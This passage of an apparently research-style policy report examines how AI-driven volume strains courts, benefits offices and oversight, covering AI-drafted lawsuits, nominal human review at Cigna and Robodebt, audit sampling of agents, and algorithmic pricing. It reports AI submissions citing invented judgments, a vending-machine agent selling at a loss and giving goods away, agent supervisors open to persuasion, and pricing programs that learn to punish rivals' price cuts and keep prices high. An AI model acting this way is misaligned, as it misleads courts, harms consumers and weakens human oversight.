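Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, since everyone gained access to chatbots at once and there was no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that hardship may explain it just as well, because people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. That should have produced more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896 while the number of plaintiffs nearly doubled.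 The response also points to the decline in federal enforcement in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. This could account for some of that year's jump, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5% in 2024.

Another objection in the response is that AI detectors can mistake human writing for a machine's, and the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for their detector didn't cover legal text. Their own sample removes much of the concern about false alarms, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022.

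*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar rise in self-representation and examined 12,842 complaints in two of the fastest-growing categories. After allowing for false alarms, 13.9% of the complaints that people had drafted freely since ChatGPT's release looked AI-written. If that share held for all 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, AI drafting would account for about 5,800 of them, or roughly a third of the increase. The true share for 2025 may be higher, because AI use was still growing. Some plaintiffs may also have learned from a chatbot that they had a claim and then written the complaint themselves, which could not be detected from the text.

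The AI-flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others, and the plaintiffs were no more likely to win. These plaintiffs were more likely to be first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't explain the pattern.

### Urgent cases in Duisburg

German social courts hear disputes over benefits, pensions and health insurance. Claimants rarely pay anything and don't need a lawyer. Suits rose by 10% in 2025 and urgent applications by 47%, according to a survey cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). In August 2026 the president of Germany's highest social court warned that AI-assisted urgent cases could block the justice system (Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026).

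One court's figures make the problem look more manageable. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) records a rise in urgent applications from 705 to 1,080, which the court's president attributes largely to AI. Judges there had to search very long submissions for the legal point, and regularly found invented judgments. (Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts, which was probably a rise in urgent applications only, since Duisburg's total caseload grew by 13.4%.)

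But Duisburg had handled larger numbers before. In 2016, it received 1,273 urgent applications about basic income support alone. Its 10,850 new cases in 2025 were fewer than in any year from 2016 to 2021. The average suit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8.

The court's judicial staffing also fell, from the equivalent of 31.3 full-time posts to 29.4, so new cases per post rose by 21%. Each post completed about 353 cases in 2025. Two more judges would have relieved the strain. At the same rate per post, the court would have completed about 11,040 cases with the previous year's staffing, more than it received, and its backlog would have shrunk instead of growing by 4.4%.

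The increase was much steeper in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) quotes figures from advocacy groups showing that urgent cases against jobcentres, which administer income support, were 125% higher from January to July than in the same months of 2025. The groups blame harsher decisions, and report that about a third of the suits completed in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. Harsher decisions and AI could both have contributed, since people whose support is cut off have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Even at Duisburg, some urgent cases followed a regional authority's change of policy on nursery assistants for disabled children.

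### Why difficult services are exposed

People tend to apply or appeal when they expect the gain to outweigh the effort. Suppose ten people have each lost €300 in benefits and have a one in three chance of getting it back by appealing, so an appeal is worth €100 to each on average. If writing one takes a weekend that most of them value at €150, most won't appeal. If a chatbot reduces the effort to the equivalent of €20, all ten may appeal, even though none has a better case than before.

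AI may bring many new users to a service that was difficult to use, especially if it pays well and sets no limit on the number or length of requests, but few to one that was already easy. Schmitz and colleagues think courts and tax offices are among the most exposed for this reason. The difficulty of using them has kept requests down without a written limit. By contrast, a rule that each person may file one tax return a year still works when filing takes no effort.

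Money Claims Online, which people in England and Wales use to sue for unpaid debts, is one of the more serious cases in the dataset. Its claims are becoming more numerous and more complex. Tomlinson and Meers report in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* that Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects many more civil claims "because AI can create them for free".

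Tomlinson and Meers also describe the clearest sign of a service falling behind, at Australia's Fair Work Commission, a workplace tribunal. The commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year, but it received about 44,000 in 2024–25 and expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. Cases began to take longer even though it added capacity. Its president calls AI the only reasonable explanation for the increase. Tomlinson and Meers are more cautious, because new laws and local circumstances can also change how many people file.

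### An office that must answer every letter

A hypothetical office must read and answer every letter it receives. Reading takes two minutes per page, deciding and replying takes 24 minutes per letter, and each officer has 125 hours a month for this work.

| Letters a month | Pages each | Hours of work | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 500 | 4 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 750 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1,067 | 9 |
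| 1,500 | 20 | 1,600 | 13 |

The length of the letters adds more work than the 50% rise in their number. A cap of one letter per person would change nothing if 1,500 people had each written once. A five-page limit would reduce the work to 850 hours, or seven officers. If each long letter also cited five judgments that took six minutes each to look up, the office would need 19 officers, whether or not the judgments were real.

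Some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, reading 4,000 pages would take 133 hours, more than an officer has in a month. The judges' association Neue Richter*innenvereinigung (2026) points out that the courts have to examine AI-written submissions carefully too. If the office is short of staff, delays can grow much faster than the workload, as in the queue example.

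### Fees, redesign and AI clerks

Governments can act fastest by making applications harder again, and had done so in 14 of the 84 cases. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 2025 Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. In November 2026 Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a "protective fee", according to the newspaper taz. The ministers' resolutions aren't binding, but the federal justice ministry often follows them (Schebitz, 2026, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*).

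A fee deters poorer people more than richer ones. Fifty euros would hardly matter to a hospital in a billing dispute, but might stop a parent whose income support has just ended. Refunding the fee to people who win doesn't help someone who can't pay it up front. Exempting the poor would exempt a large share of the people who use a social court, and would give the staff another form to check. A cap on the number of cases can also fall hardest on poorer people, because someone who lives on benefits may receive several wrong decisions in a year. Fees also don't reliably stop a surge in cases. American federal courts charge $405 to file a suit, although they can waive it, and self-represented cases still nearly doubled.

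Redesign can avoid most of these problems. An online form with short fields leaves no room for 300 pages, and a secure digital identity lets the office find earlier requests and fill in what it already knows. TNO's *When AI floods government services* (2026) points out that some benefits could go to eligible people without an application. But agencies have to agree on data standards, and legislators often have to change the law, which can take years. Schmitz and colleagues found redesigns in 13 cases, all of them small.

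Governments had introduced their own AI tools in 21 cases, usually for a single step such as sorting consultation responses. AI could save the imaginary office much of its reading time, but its use in deciding cases is more restricted. According to Bayerische Staatszeitung, the president of a Bavarian regional court argues that Germany's constitution never allows AI to replace a judge's decision, but that courts urgently need AI support. American judges may not use AI to draft opinions, according to Shah and Levy, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. American courts therefore can't easily add capacity through either AI or more judges.

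### Using the existing rules firmly

Courts and agencies already have ways to deal with bad claims and may not need new ones. American judges have coped so far by using the existing ones. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals of suits filed by people without lawyers rose from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500, with no sign that cases were taking longer.

British authorities can refuse an information request if it is vexatious or would cost too much to answer. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* explains that, under official guidance, authorities decide whether a request is vexatious by considering its burden, motive and value, regardless of who or what wrote it. These rules clearly cover AI-written requests, although they were not designed with AI in mind.

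Rules against vexatious or costly requests work best against one person who makes a nuisance of himself. A thousand people who each send one sensible request aren't vexatious, and each request might be affordable on its own. Staff also have to read a claim before they can reject it, so being strict about weak claims saves less time when every claim looks professional. Strictness would help more with invented citations, because a court could return any submission that cites nonexistent sources and make its author check them.

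Schmitz and colleagues judge that the workload has caused only moderate strain so far, and they expect governments' responses to stop most flooding. They didn't measure whether the responses in their dataset had worked, so they base this forecast mainly on earlier surges in demand, which fees and access limits brought under control. They worry more that governments in a hurry will choose fees and access limits because redesign takes too long.

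### Whom the old friction served

A fee would bring the number of cases back down, but it would keep out different people. It would deter those who can't spare the money, whereas before AI the people who stayed away were mostly those who couldn't write a legal argument or find a lawyer. Suppose an office used to receive 1,000 appeals a month, a third of them justified, and AI doubles the number without changing that share. A fee then cuts the number back to 1,000, deterring people regardless of whether their appeals are justified. The staff have as much work as they did originally, but about 333 people a month with justified appeals have given up.

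The American figures suggest that many of the new cases have some value. Settlements among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these settlements may have been worth little, but the defendants agreed to them.

Going to court was unfairly difficult before AI, too. Germany has only 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, against 11,314 in employment law, according to figures in a Bundestag document, and Duisburg's judges say that people use AI partly because they can't find a lawyer in the field. Everyone whose benefits were wrongly cut already had the right to go to court, but many never did, which is partly why the courts could keep up. If a government doesn't have the resources to let everyone use a right, it can narrow the right openly, which at least lets legislators vote on the change.

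Hurdles do less harm when they target the behaviour that causes the trouble. *Den Rechtsstaat nicht nur KI-fähig, sondern auch KI-fest machen!* (Reeßing, 2026) sets out a German judges' association's proposal to let family courts demand payment in advance for applications that merely repeat earlier ones. In the Netherlands, objections to municipal property tax valuations surged, many of them filed by companies on owners' behalf. A reform stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain types of objection, but homeowners can still object if they think their valuation is too high.

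## Human review that becomes a formality

An office with more cases than its staff can read can let software make the decisions and have an official sign them, instead of charging a fee or setting a page limit. If the law requires a person to approve each decision, the signature formally meets that requirement even if the official never opened the file. Nominal review is a person's formal approval, given too quickly or with too little information to change the outcome.

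Lawmakers usually require human approval because a person may notice something that a form or program misses, as a parking officer does when a driver is helping someone into a wheelchair. That takes time, and the amount is easy to estimate:

reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per decision / minutes each reviewer works per day

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal documents showing that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Over 40 working days, that is about 7,500 refusals a day.

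| Time per refusal | Hours of review per day | Doctors needed, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 2.5 | Less than 1 |
| 1 minute | 125 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 625 | 78 |
| 15 minutes | 1,875 | 234 |

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in a lawsuit over the refusals. But the case for calling this review nominal doesn't depend on that figure. According to the documents, one doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

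### Refusing claims in batches

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers the treatment medically necessary. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, Cigna pays. If it isn't, the claim joins a batch that a doctor can refuse with one electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

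Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which a nurse and then a doctor would examine, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying for many inexpensive tests was therefore cheaper than questioning them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost even $200, Cigna would have lost money reviewing those claims. The cost of review had protected patients from small refusals, and PxDx removed that cost while keeping the doctor's signature.

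Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. If that rate held in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals would have come with about 4.7 million automatic payments, which don't need a doctor's review. Cigna added that patients have already had the treatment, that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a different diagnosis code, and that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, does similar matching. ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims but doesn't refuse them on medical grounds, which are the reason for involving a doctor.

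Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test was meant to find one. This second refusal shows that a slower review can still be a bad one. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

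Existing rules covered these refusals. Some of Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and federal law requires administrators of employee health plans to follow the plans' terms. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care on those grounds. Patients sued in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He rejected Cigna's reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

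Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding that Cigna broke the law. He dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six named plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx hadn't handled their cases. Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals in the documents.

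ProPublica reported that a congressional committee demanded documents in May 2023, and Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) described a joint inquiry by California's insurance department and other state regulators.

Cigna could have followed the rule despite the number of claims. At an assumed $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, far less than the $135 that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test. Where a fuller review would have cost too much, Cigna could have kept paying the claims. By the usual test, the number of claims strained the rule at most, and the remedy was to enforce it.

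### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and removed the human check. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used software to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. Justice Beach (2026) describes the method, called income averaging, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

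Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then spent six months out of work on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. If they couldn't explain the difference, the government demanded repayment. Some of the supposed overpayments dated back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so the payslips that would have disproved them could be years old.

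AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a powerful public inquiry, later found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. The commission also concluded that the government's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful under the existing rules on income and benefits.

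Officials had known of the legal problem from the beginning. The department responsible for benefits policy said in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. An appeals tribunal later rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling dealt with only one person's debt, and the software kept producing more debts.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, the same month that victims began a class action. They settled in 2021 for about A$112 million. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, they negotiated another A$475 million in compensation, which Beach approved in June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. He also noted many documented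 deaths connected to the debts.

Proper checks would have been affordable. If an officer had spent three hours on each of the 433,000 people, at an assumed A$60 an hour, the checks would have cost about A$78 million, roughly a tenth of what the scheme collected, though they would presumably have shown that many of the debts didn't exist. Having an official approve each debt would have done little good if the official saw only the averaged income, because the error was in the averaging.

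### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act includes rules meant to keep human review from becoming a formality. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

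The Act sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum caseload. A company could give one overseer a clear display, a stop button and a course on automation bias, and then send that person 7,500 cases a day. A regulator could reasonably argue that such oversight isn't effective. Drozd made a similar argument when he wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't oversee the algorithm.

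The oversight duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and public benefits. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that many AI agents may not count as high-risk. They also consider the oversight duties a poor fit for agents, because people use agents precisely for their ability to work largely unsupervised.

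The Act might not have covered Robodebt or PxDx either. It classifies AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to grant or reclaim benefits, but a system only counts as AI under the Act if it infers how to produce its output. Robodebt mostly did division, and Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes.

### Approving what agents do

Suppose a company has 200 agents, each of which takes 300 actions a day that affect other people, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each action, the company would need 500 hours of review a day, or 63 full-time staff. It probably bought the agents to save labour, so it might well shorten the reviews rather than hire the staff.

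In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interacting agents can overwhelm oversight faster than people can intervene. They also explain that agents work best in software development, where a program can check the result, and struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to check it. Reviewers are therefore most needed where their time is most expensive. Mistakes also compound in long tasks, so a person who approves an agent's fortieth step may not notice that it depends on a mistake in the third.

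A company can at least require approval for its own agents. Reid and colleagues point out that it loses this control as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents, most of all on the open internet, where no common authority governs them.

Agents can also share flaws, so 200 copies of one model may all make the same mistake on the same day, which 200 clerks would be unlikely to do. Using another agent as the supervisor may not solve this, because a supervisor that runs on a similar model may be open to the same persuasion. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, the same system lost more than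 $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

### Auditing decisions instead of approving them

There is a good argument against reviewing every decision. Auditors of a large company test a sample of invoices instead of reading them all. They also look closely at the largest items and check safeguards, such as requiring one employee to approve a payment and another to send it.

Sampling works well because the necessary sample barely grows with the number of decisions. If reviewers recognise every error they see,

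chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error, whether the agents made 60,000 decisions or six million. The company with 200 agents would need fewer than seven reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 300 actions a day. Sampling is more useful when the agents share a flaw, because the same mistake recurs and one correction may fix it everywhere.

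Sampling is much worse at finding rare disasters. If six of the day's 60,000 actions would ruin a customer, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including any of them. To prevent those, the company needs controls that apply before an action goes through, such as a $100 limit on what agents can spend without permission, a day's delay on large payments, and software that rejects refunds larger than the original price. If 2% of actions still needed approval, 13 people could spend five minutes on each. Together with the sampling, this would take about 20 reviewers instead of 63 and give them time to think about each decision.

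But an audit can't replace every individual review. Small errors in a company's accounts may hardly affect the total, but a patient whose claim is wrongly refused still has to pay $350, even if 99% of refusals are correct. An insurer can sensibly let software approve claims and audit a sample of the payments, while doctors examine each claim the software would refuse. This fits California's rule, which restricts who may refuse care but not who may approve it.

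Organisations can also test whether their reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. An insurer could plant 100 plainly wrong refusals among the real ones and count how many its doctors catch. The approval rate alone is poor evidence, since a careful doctor would also approve nearly everything if the software were right 999 times in 1,000. A doctor who sees only one error in 1,000 cases may struggle to stay alert, so the planted errors could improve the review as well as measure it.

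After the Royal Commission, the Australian government said it would consider creating a statutory body to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An auditor who compared even a few hundred Robodebts with people's payslips would probably have found the flaw in income averaging. But the tribunal had already found it, and the government kept the scheme running, so an audit body would also need the power to suspend a scheme.

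## Where existing rules held: card fraud, document discovery and pricing

Failures are easier to find than successes. Robodebt led to a Royal Commission and the flash crash to two official reports, but no one holds an inquiry when a tribunal hires two more judges and keeps up with its caseload. Suppose volume rises suddenly in 100 governance regimes and ten of them fail. If researchers write about all ten but only five of the 90 that cope, two-thirds of the published cases will be failures, although only one regime in ten failed.

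To get a fair sample, a researcher would have to choose cases before knowing how they turned out. She could list every activity whose cost fell by nine-tenths within a decade, decide what would count as a rule failing, and then find out what happened to the rules for each activity. The list would include dull entries such as international phone calls, and some entries would be impossible to classify because nobody counts the violations. The 84 suspected floods that Schmitz and colleagues collected are not such a sample, because they included a service only if someone had already blamed AI for its troubles.

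Card payments and document discovery are hand-picked cases too. They are no guide to how often rules survive, but they help to explain how.

### Card fraud

In the 1960s American banks posted working credit cards to people who hadn't asked for them, and thieves took some from the mail. Congress banned unsolicited cards in 1970 and limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised purchases to $50. A 1978 law gave debit card users weaker protection. They lose at most $50 if they report a lost card within two business days of noticing, but up to $500 if they wait longer, and possibly more if they ignore a bank statement for 60 days. Congress has never raised the $50 limit for credit cards, although prices have risen roughly eightfold since 1970.

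Most of the remaining loss falls on banks and merchants, who divide it under the card networks' rules. They therefore had good reason to look for fraud, but paying people to check every purchase would have been too expensive. If fraud takes 6.5 cents of every $100, the expected loss on a $50 purchase is about three cents, enough to pay a clerk earning $20 an hour for about six seconds. In the early 1990s banks began using software that compares each purchase with the customer's usual spending and scores it for fraud risk before the sale goes through.

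The Nilson Report, a trade publication, estimates fraud on payment cards worldwide:

| Year | Card spending | Fraud losses | Fraud per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About $17 trillion | $7.6 billion | 4.5 cents |
| 2016 | $31.9 trillion | $22.8 billion | 7.2 cents |
| 2023 | $51.9 trillion | $33.8 billion | 6.5 cents |

Fraud more than quadrupled while spending tripled, but the system kept losses small enough for people to go on using cards. This held even as shopping moved online, where a thief needs only the card's number. The United States did worse than average, with about two-fifths of the losses on a quarter of the spending. Fraud also hurts customers indirectly, through higher prices and honest purchases that the software blocks.

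Bank transfers are a useful comparison with card payments, because the same banks handle both with similar technology. American law protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but customers usually bear the loss when a scammer talks them into sending money, so banks have less reason to stop those payments. Britain gave its banks more reason to stop them in October 2024, when it began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000, and to split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Like the American law of 1970, the British rule doesn't tell banks how to detect fraud.

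### Document discovery

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers used to find them by reading through boxes of paper, and they missed more than they realized. In a study published in 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron tested a computer search of about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers believed they had found at least three-quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found about a fifth.

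Email then multiplied the documents lawyers had to review. If a lawyer can read 50 emails an hour, three million emails take 60,000 hours, which would cost $3.6 million at $60 an hour. A company might settle a weak claim just to avoid that bill.

Courts and Congress changed the rules in stages. Since 1983 the federal rules had required judges to limit discovery that was out of proportion to the case. Amendments in 2006 explicitly covered electronic records and let a party object to searching sources that were too costly to access, such as old backup tapes. In 2008 Congress made it less risky to hand over a confidential legal document by accident, so lawyers no longer had to check every page as carefully. In 2015 proportionality became part of the definition of what a party may demand. Judges now weigh the likely benefit of a search against its cost, taking into account the amount at stake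 and each side's resources.

None of these changes required lawyers to use software, but judges allowed it. In technology-assisted review, a lawyer labels some documents as relevant or irrelevant, a program learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and lawyers check a sample of what it rejected. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck was the first judge to approve the method, in February 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a sex discrimination case with about three million emails. An English court followed in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property*.

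Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared software-assisted document review with manual review in 2011, using results from a government-run test. Software-assisted teams found 77% of the relevant documents on average, against 59% for people who read everything. Of the documents the software-assisted teams selected, 85% were relevant, against 32% for the manual reviewers. The software-assisted teams read only about 2% of the collection. At that rate, reviewing three million emails would take 1,200 hours instead of 60,000. Grossman and Cormack chose two of the most successful teams, so their result is good evidence that software can beat manual review, but weaker evidence that an ordinary law firm's software will.

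### What the successes had in common

By the usual test, manual checking failed in both card fraud and document discovery, because no affordable number of clerks or lawyers could have kept up. The legal duties survived because people were free to change how they met them. This supports only the modest version of the claim that existing law is enough, since courts also had to amend the discovery rules more than once.

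In card fraud and document discovery, someone had the duty to deal with the problem and the means to automate the work. Banks see every payment and lose money when they miss a fraud. A company that is sued holds its own documents, pays for the search and risks a judge's penalty if it hides anything. Banks learn of their mistakes when customers dispute a charge, and companies learn of theirs when lawyers check a sample of the documents. Both can usually correct them.

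A duty seems much less effective when the company that breaches it doesn't bear the cost. Cigna had plenty of means to check its refusals, but when it wrongly refused a claim and nobody appealed, the patient paid. Incentives aren't always enough either. Knight Capital had every reason to control its software and still lost $460 million in a morning. Two successes are also too few to rule out other explanations. Banks and large litigants are rich and experienced, and might have coped under many different rules.

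Pricing software reverses the incentive, because the seller that runs it can notice that prices are too high but profits from keeping them there.

### RealPage and the landlords

Old law applies well to some pricing software. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters brought several class actions that accused RealPage of helping landlords collude and also named about 50 of the biggest landlords and property managers as defendants (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The Justice Department also sued, under the Sherman Act of 1890.

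The government's complaint centred on private information. Rival landlords gave RealPage data that they would not have shown each other, and its software used the data to advise all of them. Ohlhausen said "a guy named Bob" may not do this. In one example from the complaint, reported by ProPublica, a landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. The example doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the software rather than other causes.

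RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. According to the Justice Department, the settlement sets different rules for training a model and for using it to recommend rents. With limited exceptions, RealPage may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it makes a recommendation. It may train models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. Real Estate News (2025) lists other terms, including a ban on models of areas smaller than a state and a duty to remove or redesign features that limit price cuts. Enforcing a statute that mentions neither software nor data therefore led to fairly detailed rules for both.

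Other claims went further or are still going:

- Greystar, the largest American landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to renters and $7 million to nine states, as Fortune (2025) reports.
- In June 2026 states filed a consent judgment with another landlord, LivCor. The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines competitively sensitive information to include property-specific data that are sensitive only when someone combines them.
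- In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth $359,925,000. They cover renters who paid rent on properties licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.
- Several states are still suing RealPage, and reject its argument that the federal settlement leaves nothing to decide (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).
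- A judge in the District of Columbia has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's own case (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Old law was flexible enough to change how the software works, but the class defendants deny wrongdoing, and neither the settlements nor any verdict has established that landlords broke the law. It is hard to say whether $360 million will deter anyone, because that depends on how much extra rent the software brought in over seven years.

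### Software that learns not to compete

The harder case is software that keeps prices high without agreement or shared data. Economists call this tacit collusion. Each seller charges more than it would in ordinary competition because it expects rivals to punish a price cut.

To find out whether programs could learn this by themselves, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices. Each program remembered only the previous period's prices. It kept a table with an estimated value for each of its own prices after each pair of past prices, which makes 15 × 15 × 15, or 3,375, entries. After every period it updated one entry:

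new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much the program cares about future profit. The programs began by choosing at random and experimented less as time passed. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. The researchers measured the result as

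profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0% means full competition and 100% means the sellers earned as much as a monopolist. Across the settings they tried, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that made the cut lost more from the price war than it gained from the cut. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers limited the programs' memory or the weight they gave to future profits, so that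 punishment couldn't work. These results are convincing evidence that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

It is less convincing as a forecast. At middling settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion*, a later critique, argues that this kind of program learns to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues had already acknowledged the slow learning, but pointed out that profits start rising much earlier and that firms can train programs before using them. When they paired trained programs with new opponents, however, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20% before recovering. The recovery took less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still be most of a year at five-minute intervals.

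### Petrol stations in Germany

There is some evidence that this happens in real markets as well as in simulations. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) studied the prices of every station in the country from 2016 to 2018.

The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes occurred within four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was already changing, which would distort the comparison. They therefore used the share of adopters across a station's brand to predict whether it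 would adopt, since head offices often help their stations install new technology.

| Local market | Change in profit margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | Up 38% |

Stations with no local rivals did not gain, as they should have if the software had merely predicted demand better. In two-station markets, margins began to rise about a year after both stations adopted the software, which fits with slow learning. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

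The figures depend on the version of the study. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe a later version in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. That version uses a slightly different test for adoption, which about 20% of stations met, and finds that margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations that all adopted. In a 2024 webinar for MSI, a marketing research institute, Ershov put the increase at 30%. The published paper by Assad and colleagues (2024) keeps the main finding that margins rise only if every station in the market adopts. Its biggest weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had the software. They also couldn't tell whether rivals had bought the same product, which would make the case more like RealPage.

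The amounts are small for each driver. In the 2021 version, prices rose by four cents a litre where both stations adopted the software, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. No driver would sue over that amount, and it's possible that no firm is liable. Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopts such software on its own breaks no competition law in most countries.

### Why faster replies change the desert town

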